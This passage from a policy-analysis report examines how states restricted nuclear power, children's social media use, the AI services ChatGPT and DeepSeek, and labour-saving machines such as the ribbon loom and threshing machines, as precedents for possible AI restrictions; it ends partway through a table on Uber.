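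Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the principle of a phase-out but in 2010 extended the lives of nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. Merkel had said in 2006 that it was absurd to close safe plants that emit no carbon dioxide, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. Three days after the tsunami, she suspended the extension, and the government ordered the oldest reactors shut down for a safety review.

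The state of Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March 2011, 16 days after the tsunami. Its premier, Stefan Mappus, was an ally of Merkel and a prominent supporter of nuclear power. He lost to Winfried Kretschmann, who became the first Green to lead a German state. Merkel had changed her nuclear policy before the vote, but her party knew then that the election was near. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to keep the oldest reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022.

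Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power before Fukushima. After the accident, it cancelled a reactor extension that was only a few months old and restored roughly the original end date. Uekoetter (2012) describes the 2011 decision as the last step in "a long farewell". Without the accident, some reactors would probably have run into the 2030s, which would have given later governments time to reconsider. The accident's most important effect may have been to persuade the conservatives to stop defending nuclear power.

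Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce, so Germany kept its last three reactors open for a few extra months, until 15 April 2023. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that shutting reactors after Fukushima cost Germany three to eight billion euros a year, mainly because burning more fossil fuel polluted the air.

Germany passes most of the tests for parallel restriction. No treaty required its decision, and the protests, the Green vote and the first phase-out law all came before Fukushima. There is little sign that it copied another state. Belgium's law is less clearly independent, because it followed Germany's by a year and Green parties sat in both governments. The Belgian Greens may well have learned from their German colleagues.

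### Had costs already stopped new reactors?

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of several reasons for the industry's decline. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* says the American industry never solved its own technical and economic problems. If they are right, governments may have been restricting something that utilities no longer wanted to build.

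For the United States, the dates strongly support this view. The boom in reactor orders was over before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have ended it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and about 28 in 1974, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled more than 40 earlier orders, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to around 3% after the 1973 oil crisis.

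The accident may still have led utilities to abandon projects under way. They cancelled about 50 reactors between 1980 and 1984. But they also faced high interest rates and a recession in those years, so the figures alone don't show how many cancellations the accident caused.

The effect of Chernobyl is also easy to overestimate. Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries that had built nuclear plants. After 1986, yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country in the 15 democracies and by no more than 0.3 in the others. But a reactor usually starts up about a decade after a utility orders it, so some of the fall in the late 1980s must reflect a drop in orders in the late 1970s. The number of American reactors kept rising after Chernobyl, to a peak of 112 in 1990, as utilities finished older projects.

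Costs explain much less outside the United States. France also faced the oil crisis and slower growth in demand, yet it built most of its reactors in the following years. Construction costs also can't explain why a country abandons a plant it has already paid for. Austria had finished Zwentendorf before voters rejected it, and the reactors Germany closed in 2011 were cheap to run. In both countries, the owners wanted to operate the plants, but political decisions prevented it.

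The cost of a reactor also depends partly on politics. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. General problems in local construction would presumably have raised the cost of both. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, since the states may have differed in other ways.

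### Stopping construction by tightening the rules

A government can halt a technology without banning it if new safety rules make it too expensive. Nuclear plants are especially vulnerable because nearly all the money goes on construction, and a utility earns nothing until the plant opens. If a regulator changes the rules during construction, the utility may have to redesign and rebuild parts of the plant while interest accumulates on its loans.

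Suppose a plant costs $1.2 billion and the utility borrows at 10% interest. If it pays for the work in equal instalments at the end of each year for six years, it will owe $1.54 billion when the work is done. If new rules stretch the same work over 12 years, it will owe $2.14 billion, or 39% more. If the rules also double the amount of work, it will owe $4.28 billion. At some point the utility does better to abandon the plant, even after spending hundreds of millions on it.

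Courts had a similar effect in Germany. A 1976 law allowed officials to license a plant only if it took every safety precaution that science and technology made possible. The law did not define this standard, so judges had to. In 1977 they ordered work to stop at four plants. Kolb found that lawsuits almost never prevented a plant from opening, but licensing officials began to prepare for every objection they could imagine, and approvals took far longer. One study he cites estimated that a unit of nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs but would have cost 6.1 without the delays caused by court orders and changes in safety rules. During the delays, demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, and many planned reactors turned out to be unnecessary.

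Protest caused delays that raised costs, and slower growth in demand then gave utilities a reason to give up, so cost and politics are not really competing explanations. In France, opponents brought lawsuits against more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, but courts dismissed or rejected nearly all of them. France had no nuclear law with general safety principles that opponents could use, so they could challenge little except the permitting procedure.

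Veto points make it harder to pass a ban, but they can also help opponents stop individual projects, because a company that wants to build a reactor needs permission from many public bodies and each can delay the project. AI data centres also need permits and large amounts of capital, so the same tactics could delay them. Those tactics would be much less effective against a company that only wants to use an existing AI model.

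Some delays and cost overruns have causes other than hostile politics. Three Mile Island revealed faults in equipment and training that regulators had good reason to correct. Builders also lose skills when they go decades without a new project. The cost of two reactors in Georgia, among the first new ones in the United States for decades, had risen from $14 billion to $23 billion by the time Makarin and colleagues wrote about them. Two South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after long delays. In China, reactors recently took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, although low wages and steady orders explain part of the difference.

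Since the 1980s, companies worldwide have abandoned 90 reactors during construction, 40 of them in the United States. Tighter rules can also reduce safety. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement instead of replacing them, and that these reactors were more likely to have accidents.

### How the energy crisis changed Belgium's mind

Belgium's law of January 2003 banned new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years, so all would close between 2015 and 2025. Parliament began making exceptions long before the energy crisis. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave the oldest reactor, Doel 1, another ten years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government agreed with the operator, Engie, to run the two newest reactors until 2035.

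Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out on 15 May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to DW. Belga's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* says two opposition parties voted with the governing majority, while the Socialists and the far left abstained. Only the Greens, who had lost heavily in the 2024 election, voted against.

In the payoff model, the direct cost of the restriction rose and the political gain fell. Gas had been the obvious substitute for nuclear power, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it expensive and exposed the danger of relying on Russian supplies. Closing reactors also made it harder to cut carbon emissions. With the Greens weaker, and 14 years after Fukushima, few politicians stood to lose votes by changing their position.

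A temporary political majority can have a lasting effect if it closes nuclear plants, because later governments can repeal the law more easily than they can reopen or replace the reactors. Three of Belgium's seven reactors had closed by the time of the vote, and two more closed later that year. In October 2026 Prime Minister Bart De Wever had draft laws ready to nationalise all seven if talks with Engie failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The two sides have since given themselves until 12 December to agree on the terms of a sale (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026).

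Other states have also moved away from restriction, again without a treaty requiring it. Denmark's parliament approved a study of nuclear power after banning it for 40 years. France had begun to retreat before the crisis. Power Technology reports that France had regarded its 50% target as a threat to its energy security since 2017. Taiwan's restriction outlasted its public support. In 2018 voters repealed the legal deadline for closing the reactors, but the government let the reactors' licences expire anyway. In an August 2025 referendum, most voters supported restarting the last plant if it was safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

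The rollbacks also look like similar responses to a common shock, though they varied, as the responses to the accidents did. Germany delayed its last closures by only a few months, partly because the utilities had spent years preparing to shut down and had no new fuel on order.

### What happened to nuclear power worldwide

| Year | Operating reactors | Nuclear electricity, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
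| 1985 | 363 | About 1,500 |
| 1989 | 420 | About 1,900 |
| 2006 | About 440 | About 2,660 |
| 2012 | About 440 | About 2,350 |
| 2024 | About 440 | About 2,670 |

The world added 57 reactors in the four years after 1985 and only about 20 in the next 35 years. Nuclear output kept rising until 2006 because newer reactors were larger and operators learned to run them for more of the year. It fell by more than a tenth after Fukushima, mostly because Japan shut down its reactors, and did not recover until 2024. World electricity use kept growing, so nuclear power's share fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

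National restrictions did not cause all of this. American orders began to fall before the accidents, and the United States abandoned more reactors than any other country even though it never had a national ban. Cheap gas and, later, cheap wind and solar power also gave utilities alternatives. But the restrictions, the delays and the loss of experienced builders probably made one another worse.

Construction moved to Asia. In 1985 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors. China had none then, 13 at the end of 2010 and nearly 60 by 2025, when it was building almost half of the reactors under construction worldwide. After Fukushima, its government stopped approving new plants for 19 months to review their safety, then resumed approvals on the coast while holding back inland projects. China had no opposition party or independent court that could extend the pause.

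Electricity is hard to send between continents, so China's reactors did not undo Europe's closures in the way that imported soybeans undid its restrictions on GM crops. Leakage did occur between neighbouring countries. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 but buys electricity from France and Switzerland, which produce much of theirs in nuclear plants.

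## Copying a first mover: age limits on social media and blocks on AI services

Age limits on social media spread within two years, after Australia passed a minimum age of 16 and the platforms stayed in the country, whereas nuclear phase-outs came one at a time over four decades. Governments that followed Australia gave up little, since most of the companies are foreign and the excluded users are a minority too young to vote. Blocks on two AI services, ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, spread much less.

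### How Australia came to act first

Teenagers' mental health worsened in several rich countries during the 2010s, while smartphones and social media became common. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2024 bestseller, *The Anxious Generation*, that phones were largely to blame, and proposed keeping under-16s off social media. Critics replied that most studies found only weak correlations, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Governments acted while researchers still disagreed about the harm.

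Newspapers and parents' groups in Australia campaigned for a minimum age for social media during 2024. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law in September, and parliament passed it in late November. YouGov polls found that 61% of Australians supported a ban in August, before his promise, and 77% in November. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must keep under-16s from holding accounts, and those that systematically fail face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

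Australia's law was the first blanket national ban on social media for children, but other governments had already imposed narrower restrictions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* reports that China put time limits and curfews on online gaming from 2019 and extended similar rules to social media in 2023. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Florida has barred under-14s from some platforms and that Utah, Texas and Arkansas have tried to require parental consent.

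### Laws in force and laws announced

By 14 October 2026, more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions, according to *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026). Perrino names 11 countries that had passed or implemented national limits. Four of them had measures that were not yet due to start, so only the seven in the first row below had implemented any.

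| Position in mid-October 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| In force | Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Vietnam |
| Adopted, not yet in force | Malaysia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |
| Proposed or under discussion (examples) | Austria, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Passed by parliament, then struck down | France |
| Full ban ruled out or opposed | Estonia, Mexico, South Africa |

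Some of the "bans" are much weaker than Australia's. Brazil lets under-16s keep their accounts but requires platforms to link the accounts to a parent's. In Britain, a 2026 act lets ministers restrict access through regulations, which they planned to introduce by Christmas and bring into effect in spring 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

If only China counts as having a restriction at the start of 2024, the number of states with one in force rose from one to seven of the 193 United Nations members. On the yes-or-no scoring used for GM crops, the standard deviation rose from 0.07 to 0.19. National policies have diverged slightly across the world because a few states have adopted restrictions and most have not.

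### Copying or shared pressure?

No treaty obliged any of these states to act, but EU law may come to require limits in Europe. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media and limit access for those aged 13 and 14. Perrino says the act would override national proposals in all 27 EU members. If it passes, the European limits will be an example of harmonization under EU law.

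Public demand was widespread. An Ipsos survey that Perrino cites found majorities for banning under-14s from social media in every country it covered. In Britain, 9 in 10 parents who responded to a consultation held from March to May 2026 supported an under-16 ban, according to the UK government's *Growing up online* (2026). That figure is probably too high, because people who feel strongly are more likely to respond. In a July poll reported in The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen unveils new EU law on child online safety* (2026), 92% of Europeans wanted more done to protect children online, but this is weaker evidence still, since more protection need not mean a ban.

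Politicians also openly looked to Australia. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that she was watching Australia's policy closely to decide what Europe should do. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he was open to an Australian-style approach, according to CEPA. The differing age limits suggest that governments copied the idea more than Australia's text. Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain chose 16, as Australia had, while Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Greece and France chose 15 and Austria is preparing a limit of 14. This fits Holzinger and Knill's expectation that policies converge more on whether a rule exists than on its details.

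Countries with similar public opinion often did not adopt a ban, so public demand was not enough to produce one. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights experts should engage in age assurance standards* reports that surveys have found support for a ban among parents in Australia, the United States, Britain, Malaysia and India. Yet the United States has no national ban, and a researcher at UC Davis says American lawmakers are more hesitant to propose one. India has no national ban either, although Daily Sabah's *Australia to Europe* reports that the state of Karnataka announced one for under-16s in March 2026. Public demand was not always necessary either, since China and the United Arab Emirates restricted access although their governments do not need to win competitive national elections.

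Most likely, parents in many countries had similar worries, and Australia's law affected when and how governments responded. France would probably have acted anyway, because it had already passed a parental-consent law for under-15s in 2023, though that law never took effect. Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia seem less likely to have all chosen an age limit of 16 within two years without Australia's example.

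### What a precedent changes

In Braun and Gilardi's model, a foreign precedent can lower the cost of reform, $C$, because officials have a law to adapt. It can also raise the chance of success, $p$, because opponents can no longer say that no democracy would pass such a law. A government acts when its expected gain exceeds $C/p$. Suppose $C=0.30$ and $p=0.5$ before the first country acts, so the threshold is 0.60. If the precedent changes these to 0.20 and 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.25. Governments with an expected gain of 0.4 will now act, even though their voters are no angrier and nobody has shown that the policy works.

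This differs from a threshold cascade, in which each restriction reduces the competitive loss for the next state. An age limit causes little competitive loss to begin with, because it applies to users within the country and a platform cannot escape it by moving its offices. Bradford would expect a rule to spread through company policy when firms find it impractical to vary by country. Platforms can set different age limits for each country, so Australia's limit did not spread this way, and each government had to pass its own.

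Precedent helped less where a national court could strike down the law. France's parliament passed its ban on under-15s on 21 July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down on 14 August. According to 罗 (2026), in *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the Council accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim. But it found the ban too broad, because it did not distinguish between platforms by their functions and risks or allow for a child's maturity and family situation. It also found that the ban would have made all users prove their age without adequate rules on how to check it or protect their privacy. President Macron wants parliament to adopt a new version by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*.

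### Early results in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). The share who had used such a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. A separate study found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media (Stanciuc, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026).

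Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 under-16s' accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many children left the platforms, because one child may have several accounts and can open another after losing one. In eSafety's survey, most children who had accounts before the ban either still had them or had made new ones.

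Few children needed technical skill to get round the ban. Only 7% of Australian children told researchers they had used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Perrino says that easier methods exist and that some children have drawn on moustaches to fool age checks. There was no sign that children turned to AI instead, as their use of chatbots did not change by a statistically significant amount (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

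These results cover the first few months, and enforcement may improve. eSafety is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine. A limit might also do more for children who have not yet joined than for teenagers who already have accounts and friends online.

Other governments acted before they knew whether Australia's ban worked. Indonesia's ban began in March 2026, and Britain confirmed its plans on 15 June, ten days before researchers published one of the first evaluations. By then, they could have learned from Australia mainly that a ban was politically survivable. The spread has continued since the disappointing results came out, with the Commission proposing the KIDS Act. Perrino, however, sees a growing preference for rules on how platforms design their services, and counts Canada's proposed law among the alternatives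 to a ban.

### Pressure from Washington and the platforms

American pressure began before the Australian ban took effect. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called the head of eSafety to testify before Congress. The BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify* quotes his complaint that Australian enforcement "threatens speech of American citizens". Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands* reports that she later faced a threat of contempt proceedings.

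Washington also tried to dissuade Britain. The American embassy told the British consultation that it preferred narrow rules on adult content and that a ban could "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies" (Nation.Cymru, *UK set to defy US over social media ban for children*). Britain confirmed the ban within days of the submission becoming public. In September 2026 the White House warned Australia about a separate draft law on algorithmic feeds and grouped the law's penalties with digital services taxes (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). A trade dispute could make restrictions on foreign companies much more expensive, but neither Australia nor Britain has backed down so far.

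The platforms have resisted more successfully in Malaysia. The government planned to make them check users' government identity documents from June 2026, but postponed this to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. Perrino reports that they raised concerns about data security. Refusing may have been less risky for them because Malaysia is a smaller market than Britain, but checking official documents is also a more demanding requirement than Australia's.

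### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and that nothing stopped children from using the service. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

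No other EU member followed Italy with a block, although all had the same data protection law and a regulator that could enforce it. Regulators in France, Spain and Canada responded by opening investigations instead, and in April European regulators set up a task force to share information.

The legal route was at least as easy as for social media bans, so politics probably explains the difference. The Italian authority acted on its own judgement, without a campaign behind it, and even Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the block disproportionate. The block also took a popular tool away from adults, some of whom used it for work. OpenAI's quick changes then removed much of the case for copying the block, and the task force gave other regulators an alternative to cutting off the service.

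### DeepSeek and government devices

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones and briefly topped app charts. Within days, governments began restricting the service because it stored users' data in China, where they feared the state could gain access to it.

| Date in 2025 | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Data regulator orders a block on processing Italian users' data |
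| 31 January | Texas | Ban on state government devices |
| Early February | Taiwan | Ban in government agencies |
| 4 February | Australia | Ban on federal government devices |
| February | South Korea | Ministries block access; new downloads stop nationwide until April |
| July | Czech Republic | Ban in public administration |

Most of these measures covered only officials. A government can usually tell its own staff which software to use without a new law, and no member of the public loses anything. Many governments also had a template in their 2022 and 2023 bans on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok on official devices.

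Extending a ban to the public would have required a stronger legal basis and annoyed users. It would also still have left anyone with suitable hardware able to run DeepSeek's models without sending data to China, because the company publishes the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

It is hard to say how much these governments copied one another. They made similar decisions within a week, but each may have reacted separately to DeepSeek's sudden popularity, or they may have acted on warnings exchanged between allied security services. Neither explanation involves public hostility to AI. The restrictions also did not limit AI as such, since officials who could no longer use DeepSeek could turn to an American chatbot.

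### What carries over to AI

The easiest AI restrictions to copy will be those that resemble the social media limits, and some are already part of the same proposals. The KIDS Act would switch off AI chatbots for minors (Stanciuc, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, 2026), and the British plans cover "romantic companion" chatbots (Lewis Silkin, *A line in the sand*, 2026). A government that already requires age checks for social media can easily extend them to chatbots.

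Restrictions on AI at work would be much harder to adopt than age limits on social media because they would affect adults who vote and employers who compete with foreign firms. A precedent abroad could show that such a law was constitutional and popular, but every government would still have to weigh the losses to its own economy.

Governments can restrict companies based in their own territory. China's limits on minors apply to Chinese platforms. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that California, where Meta and Google are based, passed a law in September 2026 banning addictive features for under-16s. But both measures protect children, and California restricted certain features without barring children from the platforms. Neither is good evidence that a government would stop its own companies from building AI or selling it to adults.

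A first mover can also deter other countries. Australia's ban had disappointing results, but it did not visibly damage the economy or drive the platforms away. If the first country to restrict AI at work lost investment soon afterwards, opponents elsewhere could cite the loss even if the restriction had not caused it.

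## What earlier job losses to machines led governments to do

Workers have sometimes persuaded governments to ban machines. Over about a century, cities and states in early modern Europe banned or restricted the ribbon loom because ribbon makers feared losing their livelihoods. This is the closest precedent for parallel restriction driven by job losses. The restrictions ended with one of those states paying weavers to install the loom. Since then, workers facing labour displacement (the loss of jobs, hours or openings because a machine or program does their tasks) have more often won delays, payments or rules for a single trade.

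### A century of bans on the ribbon loom

A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom moved a row of shuttles together, so one person could make 16 or more ribbons at once. On some versions, a boy who knew nothing about weaving could work all the shuttles. Ribbons were a large business because people used them to fasten clothes as well as decorate them. In many towns, only members of a guild, an association that controlled entry to a craft, could make ribbons for sale.

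The oldest story about the loom comes from a Venetian book of 1636. It repeats a report that, about fifty years earlier, Danzig's council suppressed such a machine because it feared the machine would turn many workers into beggars, and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The killing may be a legend, but the later restrictions are better documented.

| Date | Authority | Measure |
|---|---|---|
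| About 1620 | Leiden | Ban after weavers rioted |
| 1623 | Dutch Republic | Limits on use, renewed in 1639 and 1648 and eased in 1661 |
| 1664 | Nuremberg and the Spanish Netherlands | Bans |
| 1666 | Frankfurt | Refusal to let an applicant set up a loom |
| 1676 | Cologne | Ban |
| 1685 | Holy Roman Emperor | Ban across the Empire, renewed in 1719 |
| 1720 | Saxony | Ban, lifted in 1765 |

In Leiden, domestic pressure clearly came first. Until 1685 the German cities acted without an imperial law requiring them to. The imperial ban was harmonization, but it grew out of the local bans. Braid makers and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne had asked the Count of Hanau to seek a prohibition for all of Germany, much as European governments later sought common environmental standards so that others could not undercut them.

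The cities' decisions probably depended on one another. Young craftsmen travelled from town to town for work, and a guild could refuse to recognise anyone who had worked on a forbidden machine. As late as 1749, Prussia had to threaten fines to stop guilds from treating men who used the loom as dishonoured. A city that allowed the loom therefore risked trouble with guilds elsewhere, even if its own weavers accepted it.

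### How Basel undid the bans

Merchants evaded the bans almost at once. When the Spanish Netherlands banned the loom in 1664, its government complained that merchants were smuggling in machine-made ribbons from Vianen and Culemborg, two small towns to the north. The Dutch also prohibited exporting the loom, but according to Burghartz, in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus 1670–1810*, a Basel merchant named Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one out of Haarlem in 1667.

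Basel had 22 of the new looms by 1670, when its guild weavers asked the council to stop them. The merchants offered to pay a new export tax on their ribbons, and Burghartz reports that this helped persuade the council to allow the looms. Topkaya, Hochreiter and Heiniger describe a compromise in *Produzieren und Finanzieren* that banned the looms inside the city walls but not in the surrounding countryside, where merchants could hire families to weave at home. They add that this gave Basel an advantage over Krefeld, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, which had banned the looms.

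By the 1680s Basel was the leading seller of silk ribbons in the Empire. The imperial ban of 1685 covered the sale of ribbons made on the new looms, so in principle it also applied to foreign producers, whom a ban on only using the looms would not have affected. But a sales ban only works if somebody enforces it at the market. After Augsburg's braid makers secured its renewal in 1719, Basel's merchants warned that thousands of people would starve. Their diplomacy in Vienna achieved little, but they reached a fairly cheap arrangement in Frankfurt that kept the city's trade fair open to them.

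Authorities hardly enforced the bans by the early eighteenth century, according to *Tirer d'eux leurs secrets*, an article on the philosopher Leibniz and craft knowledge. Cheap ribbons still reached German markets, and weavers with ordinary looms kept losing business. The bans therefore failed to save many of the jobs they were meant to protect, and they left the profits from the new loom to Basel.

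In July 1749, Prussia's king allowed ribbon makers throughout his lands to use the loom. He explained in his edict that Prussian weavers could not compete with the much cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbons flooding in. He also called it an abuse to reject a useful machine merely because other states disapproved of it in their laws. Saxony lifted its ban in 1765, partly because other German states had already lifted theirs, and offered 50 thalers for every loom that could weave 12 to 15 silk ribbons at once. In the payoff model, the competitive loss, $d$, was large, and each repeal increased the remaining states' losses from keeping their bans.

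Historians disagree about how far guilds were to blame for such bans. *Between Innovation and Resistance* (2024), a study of Italian ribbon making, describes a split between historians who think guilds encouraged invention and those who think they stifled it. In *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, edited by Epstein and Prak (2008), Ulrich Pfister points out that guilds trained the skilled workers whom the new ribbon loom needed, even when their members opposed it. In the same book, Francesca Trivellato writes that merchants usually favoured labour-saving inventions and skilled craftsmen usually did not, though both belonged to guilds. A guild's position therefore depended on which members controlled it.

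### Britain refuses to protect the croppers

English ribbon weavers attacked the new looms too. In August 1675, crowds in London destroyed at least 85 looms belonging to 24 owners, according to a history quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. But the loom stayed in use, and Coventry later became the centre of English ribbon making.

The croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the loose fibres on its surface and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. They had a better legal case, because an act of the 1550s prohibited gig mills, machines that did the raising. Around 1800 the croppers asked Parliament to enforce the act, and clothiers asked Parliament to repeal it. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws, including the ban on gig mills, from 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

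The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The first were stocking makers, who objected less to new machines than to employers who used existing ones to make shoddy goods with untrained, badly paid labour. Yorkshire's croppers joined in 1812 and attacked the frames that were replacing hand shears. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. In 1817 the croppers told Parliament that 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only some.

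### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers had even less political power than the croppers, but their protests may have done more to slow the spread of machines. The "Captain Swing" riots, named after another imaginary leader, began in Kent in August 1830. Labourers burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

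Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% of the others. After adjusting for population, occupations, distance from the first riot and other differences, they found that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

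That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided the machines where they expected trouble, or some other local grievance may have accompanied them. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil as a source of variation that nobody chose. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers tended to grow less wheat on heavy clay. If soil affects riots only through the machines, the effect of one machine is

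$$\frac{\text{change in riots due to heavy soil}}{\text{change in machines due to heavy soil}} = \frac{-0.218}{-0.034} \approx 6.4$$

Both changes here compare a parish with only heavy soil to one with none. The effect of 6.4 riots per advertised machine looks far too large because most machines never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement for one. If about one in nine machines was advertised everywhere, each actual machine would have added roughly 0.7 riots.

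The method would fail if soil suited to wheat made parishes more rebellious for reasons unrelated to machines. Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and unrest before 1830, or between soil and spending on the poor, which makes this less likely. A simpler analysis suggested that machines had about a third as much effect on unrest in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where workers could find other jobs. It also suggested a larger effect where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals.

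The government sent troops instead of banning threshing machines, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned escaped execution. Some local magistrates had advised farmers to give up their machines, but the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates to stop. Many farmers still left their machines unused. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé considered this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the nineteenth century. An early working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article does not repeat the claim.

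Coventry's ribbon weavers won a similar delay. In 1831 a crowd burned down a factory built to test steam-powered ribbon looms, and the factory's backers gave up because local feeling was so strong. By 1838 Congleton, Leek and Derby together had nearly 600 power looms for silk, and by 1840 a Coventry factory was weaving ribbons by steam. Intimidation delayed the machines in Coventry by less than ten years, because competitors in other towns were free to use them.

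### Did the outcome depend on who held power?

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that governments block labour-saving machines when they fear displaced workers more than they value the gains. For most of history, rulers gained little from such machines and had good reason to fear unrest, so they often sided with craftsmen. Competition between states changed this, because a country that fell behind economically might also fall behind militarily. In Britain, merchants and manufacturers had also gained influence over Parliament, while most workers could not vote. Frey concludes that Britain industrialised first partly because its government was willing to defend machines by force.

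The croppers' defeat fits this argument well. So does the fact that Basel's council listened to merchants who offered it tax revenue. Frey also warns that workers today, unlike the Luddites, can vote, so they might succeed in blocking AI or other automation.

Prussia fits the argument about domestic power less well. Its king did not answer to a parliament of manufacturers, and he lifted the restriction because foreign ribbons were outcompeting Prussian ones. Competition between states may therefore be enough to end a restriction without any change in who governs. The argument also does not explain the riots of 1830, when labourers with no political power still made farmers afraid to use machines.

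Workers with the vote have not often demanded bans either. Most men in industrial democracies could vote by the 1920s, and unions were strong after 1945, yet governments rarely prohibited machines in factories or offices. Frey argues that many machines then created new and better-paid jobs, so workers had more to gain from accepting them. The weaker effect of threshing machines near manufacturing towns supports this. Whether displaced workers want a ban therefore depends partly on their other job prospects, though their political power may determine whether they get one.

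### Taxi drivers against Uber

Taxi drivers came closer than any other modern group to winning similar restrictions in many countries at once. Uber, an American company founded in 2009, lets passengers book a car through an app. In Europe its cheapest service, UberPop, used private drivers without a taxi licence. Licensed drivers were losing work to other drivers rather than to machines, but the app still threatened their income, and they organised large protests in London, Paris, Berlin and Madrid on the same day in June 2014.

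Between December 2014 and September 2015, courts in the Netherlands, Spain, Germany, Italy and Belgium ruled against UberPop. France had tightened its law in 2014, and Uber suspended the service there in July 2015 after violent protests. No treaty required any of this. In 2017 the EU's highest court confirmed that Uber was a transport service, which left states free to regulate it. Courts mostly applied existing national licensing laws, so the decisions look more like similar responses to the same shock than countries copying each other.

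The results depended on more than protest. London's taxi drivers protested too, but Uber's drivers fitted British law's existing category of licensed minicabs, and the company stayed. In *Regulating Uber* (2018), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared Germany, Sweden and the United States and found that the company's arrival started a different argument in each.

| Country | Institutions before Uber | Main argument | Result |
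|---|---|---|---|
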